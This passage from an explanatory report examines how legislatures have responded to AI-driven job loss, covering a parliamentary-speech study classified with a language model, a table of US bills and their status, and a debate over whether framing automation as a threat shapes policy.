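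Other states were still writing their own rules that summer, and the public was wary (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). In October, the federal Department of Transportation set out a path from limited use of automated trucks to broader deployment (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

A vivid warning and a strong union were enough to win lopsided votes in California's legislature, but the governor vetoed the bills twice. The union had more success keeping driverless trucks out of bills that would have helped them, since blocking a change takes fewer allies than making one. It is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered, because supporters of requiring a human operator also argued that a fully loaded truck without a driver was dangerous. Safety may have been reason enough for many legislators to vote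 for the bills, even if nobody had mentioned jobs.

### A million and a half speeches

In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (September 2026), Chueri and Törnberg analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms connected with AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 speeches, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. They also used the model to classify whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, or both, and what the speaker wanted done. They did not give it the speaker's party. In a check of 538 speeches, the model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and somewhat less often on the finer categories.

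Politicians talked about AI and work more each year, but still rarely. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of them that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these figures mean that speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

The responses that speakers proposed were as follows.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
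|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, support for firms that adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

Earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect much more talk of compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost work to AI so far to form a group that parties want to win over. The researchers also counted robot taxes as regulation, although a government could use the revenue to compensate workers.

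Parties differed mainly in how they described AI. In speeches that expressed a clear view, the radical left described it as a threat to workers about 90% of the time, while conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity 80% to 86% of the time. Social democrats mentioned both about equally. Workers whose jobs machines might take are more likely than others to vote for the radical right, yet its politicians talked about AI much as other right-wing parties did, stressing national strength and the danger of falling behind. Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

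Speakers who described AI as a threat mostly wanted regulation, and those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. This is a correlation within speeches, so it doesn't show that the description came before the policy preference. A politician who already wants to regulate technology companies has reason to call AI a threat.

Much of the proposed regulation had little to do with replacing workers, either. Job displacement and lost income made up 53.1% of what speakers said about threats, but only 27.2% of what they said about regulation concerned safeguards against displacement. That was roughly 6% of all the responses in the table. Copyright and protection for the media and creative industries was the largest topic within regulation, at 36.1%. Artists and publishers have organisations and existing laws to appeal to, which may explain why their concerns took up more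 of the debate than those of office workers.

Chueri and Törnberg studied speeches but did not check which proposals became law. They included only parliaments whose records they could obtain broken down by speaker.

### American proposals and what became of them

Since 2025, US politicians have proposed many measures on AI and employment but enacted very few. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Date | What it would do | Status |
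|---|---|---|---|
| New York's question on layoff notices | March 2025 | Ask employers whether automation contributed | In force, without a new statute |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Make large companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs | Introduced and sent to a Senate committee |
| Investing in American Workers Act | December 2025 | Encourage employers to pay for training through the tax code | Introduced |
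| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | March 2026 | Stop the construction of new AI data centres | Proposed |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | March 2026 | Create a commission on how workers can adapt | Introduced |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | June 2026 | Take a one-time 50% tax from AI companies for a public fund | Proposed |
| Federal job guarantee resolution | October 2026 | Call for public jobs that pay at least $25 an hour | Reintroduced |

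Of these, only New York's question has taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul's administration was able to add it quickly because the notices it appears on already existed. Hardly any employers have answered yes.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), sponsored by Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley, would collect similar information nationally. The Department of Labor would publish the results, including which jobs AI had eliminated and which workers employers were retraining. In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025), Warner says that good policy starts with good data. Senators who disagree about taxes and regulation can still agree to count layoffs. But companies would be reporting their own reasons, so they could exaggerate AI's role (AI-washing) or leave it out, as some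 do in existing announcements and forms.

Seven months later the bill had not become law. In mid-June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Warner has meanwhile sponsored the training and commission bills in the table (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). The proposed commission would repeat Congress's 1964 response.

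The most alarming warning came from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose staff on the Senate labour committee published a report in October 2025 saying that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT to estimate how much of each occupation's work machines could do, so it has the same weakness as other automatability scores that people repeat as forecasts. The report's proposals included a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a tax on robots. Sanders later proposed the data-centre moratorium with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and then the wealth fund. None of these proposals has become law.

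Economists made a more cautious appeal in July 2026. Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026) describes their statement, "We Must Act Now", whose signatories included 15 Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and called for institutions and incentives to steer AI toward helping workers. But they proposed no specific laws for legislators to vote on, and they gave no dates or list of threatened occupations. Leaving out these details probably made it easier for economists who disagree about taxes, and for employees of companies that sell AI, to sign the same text.

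In October, Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, with local bodies running the jobs. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) connects the resolution with fears about AI. Such a resolution states what the House thinks the government should do, but does not create jobs by itself.

Despite the warnings, the Trump administration has cut federal programmes that teach workers new skills, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Garekar. Unions have achieved more through contracts than through Congress. Journalists at Politico, for example, won an arbitration case that forced its owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026 because the tools had published reports full of errors without an editor's review. Their contract gave them a right they could enforce immediately, but it covers only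 Politico employees.

The country has so far had no general loss of jobs to AI, so high unemployment has played little part in this period. In that respect, the period resembles the early years of the trucking dispute more than 1961, except that most office workers have no union comparable to the Teamsters.

### Does the framing decide the policy?

Some people who study these debates think how politicians describe job loss makes some kinds of law more likely than others. Suppose legislators hear that AI will soon settle most insurance claims. If they consider this inevitable, they can only help the claims handlers afterwards, with benefits, a basic income or retraining. If they think developers and insurers are choosing this, they can try to change that choice, for instance by funding tools that make handlers more valuable, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose. If they see AI mainly as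 a threat, they may restrict it, perhaps by requiring a person to approve every refusal to pay. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies similarly, into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

The link between threats and restrictions has the most support. It appears in the parliamentary speeches and in the trucking bills, whose supporters warned about both jobs and safety. The retraining law of 1962 and the guaranteed income in "The Triple Revolution" also fit the pattern, since their supporters expected automation to continue and wanted to help people adapt to it.

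Other cases fit this argument badly. The 1966 commission denied that automation was causing mass unemployment and still recommended a minimum income, so opposite diagnoses led to the same remedy. Sanders has used one forecast to argue for a restriction, a tax and shorter working hours. In the parliamentary speeches, parties of every kind proposed training about equally often, whether they feared or welcomed AI. Chueri and Törnberg did not record whether speakers thought job loss was inevitable, so their study can't test that part of the argument. There is also little to say about laws that follow from treating AI's direction as a choice, because no American measure that has taken effect is designed to redirect what developers build.

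A simpler explanation is that governments use the tools they already have. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a problem that fits them. Pennsylvania had been retraining workers for a decade before Congress passed the 1962 law, and the federal government had funded vocational education since 1917. New York added a question to an existing form. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of a history by Prout describes a coalition that repeatedly proposed the same remedies, including better unemployment data, shorter hours, a basic income and more training. Most of these are being debated again. Pressley first introduced a job-guarantee resolution in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the 1966 commission had already wanted the government to be the employer of last resort.

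This objection explains where the proposals come from better than it explains which of them succeed. In 1974 Congress could have offered workers displaced by machines the same benefits as workers displaced by imports, and the prevailing story about foreign competition may be one reason it did not. Researchers could look for a similar effect now by following bills that predate the current fear of AI. If warnings about job loss help such bills, Pressley's resolution should have gained more sponsors since 2021 than her proposals on unrelated subjects. The new sponsors should also come from districts where people hear more about AI, even when unemployment and union membership there are no higher than elsewhere.
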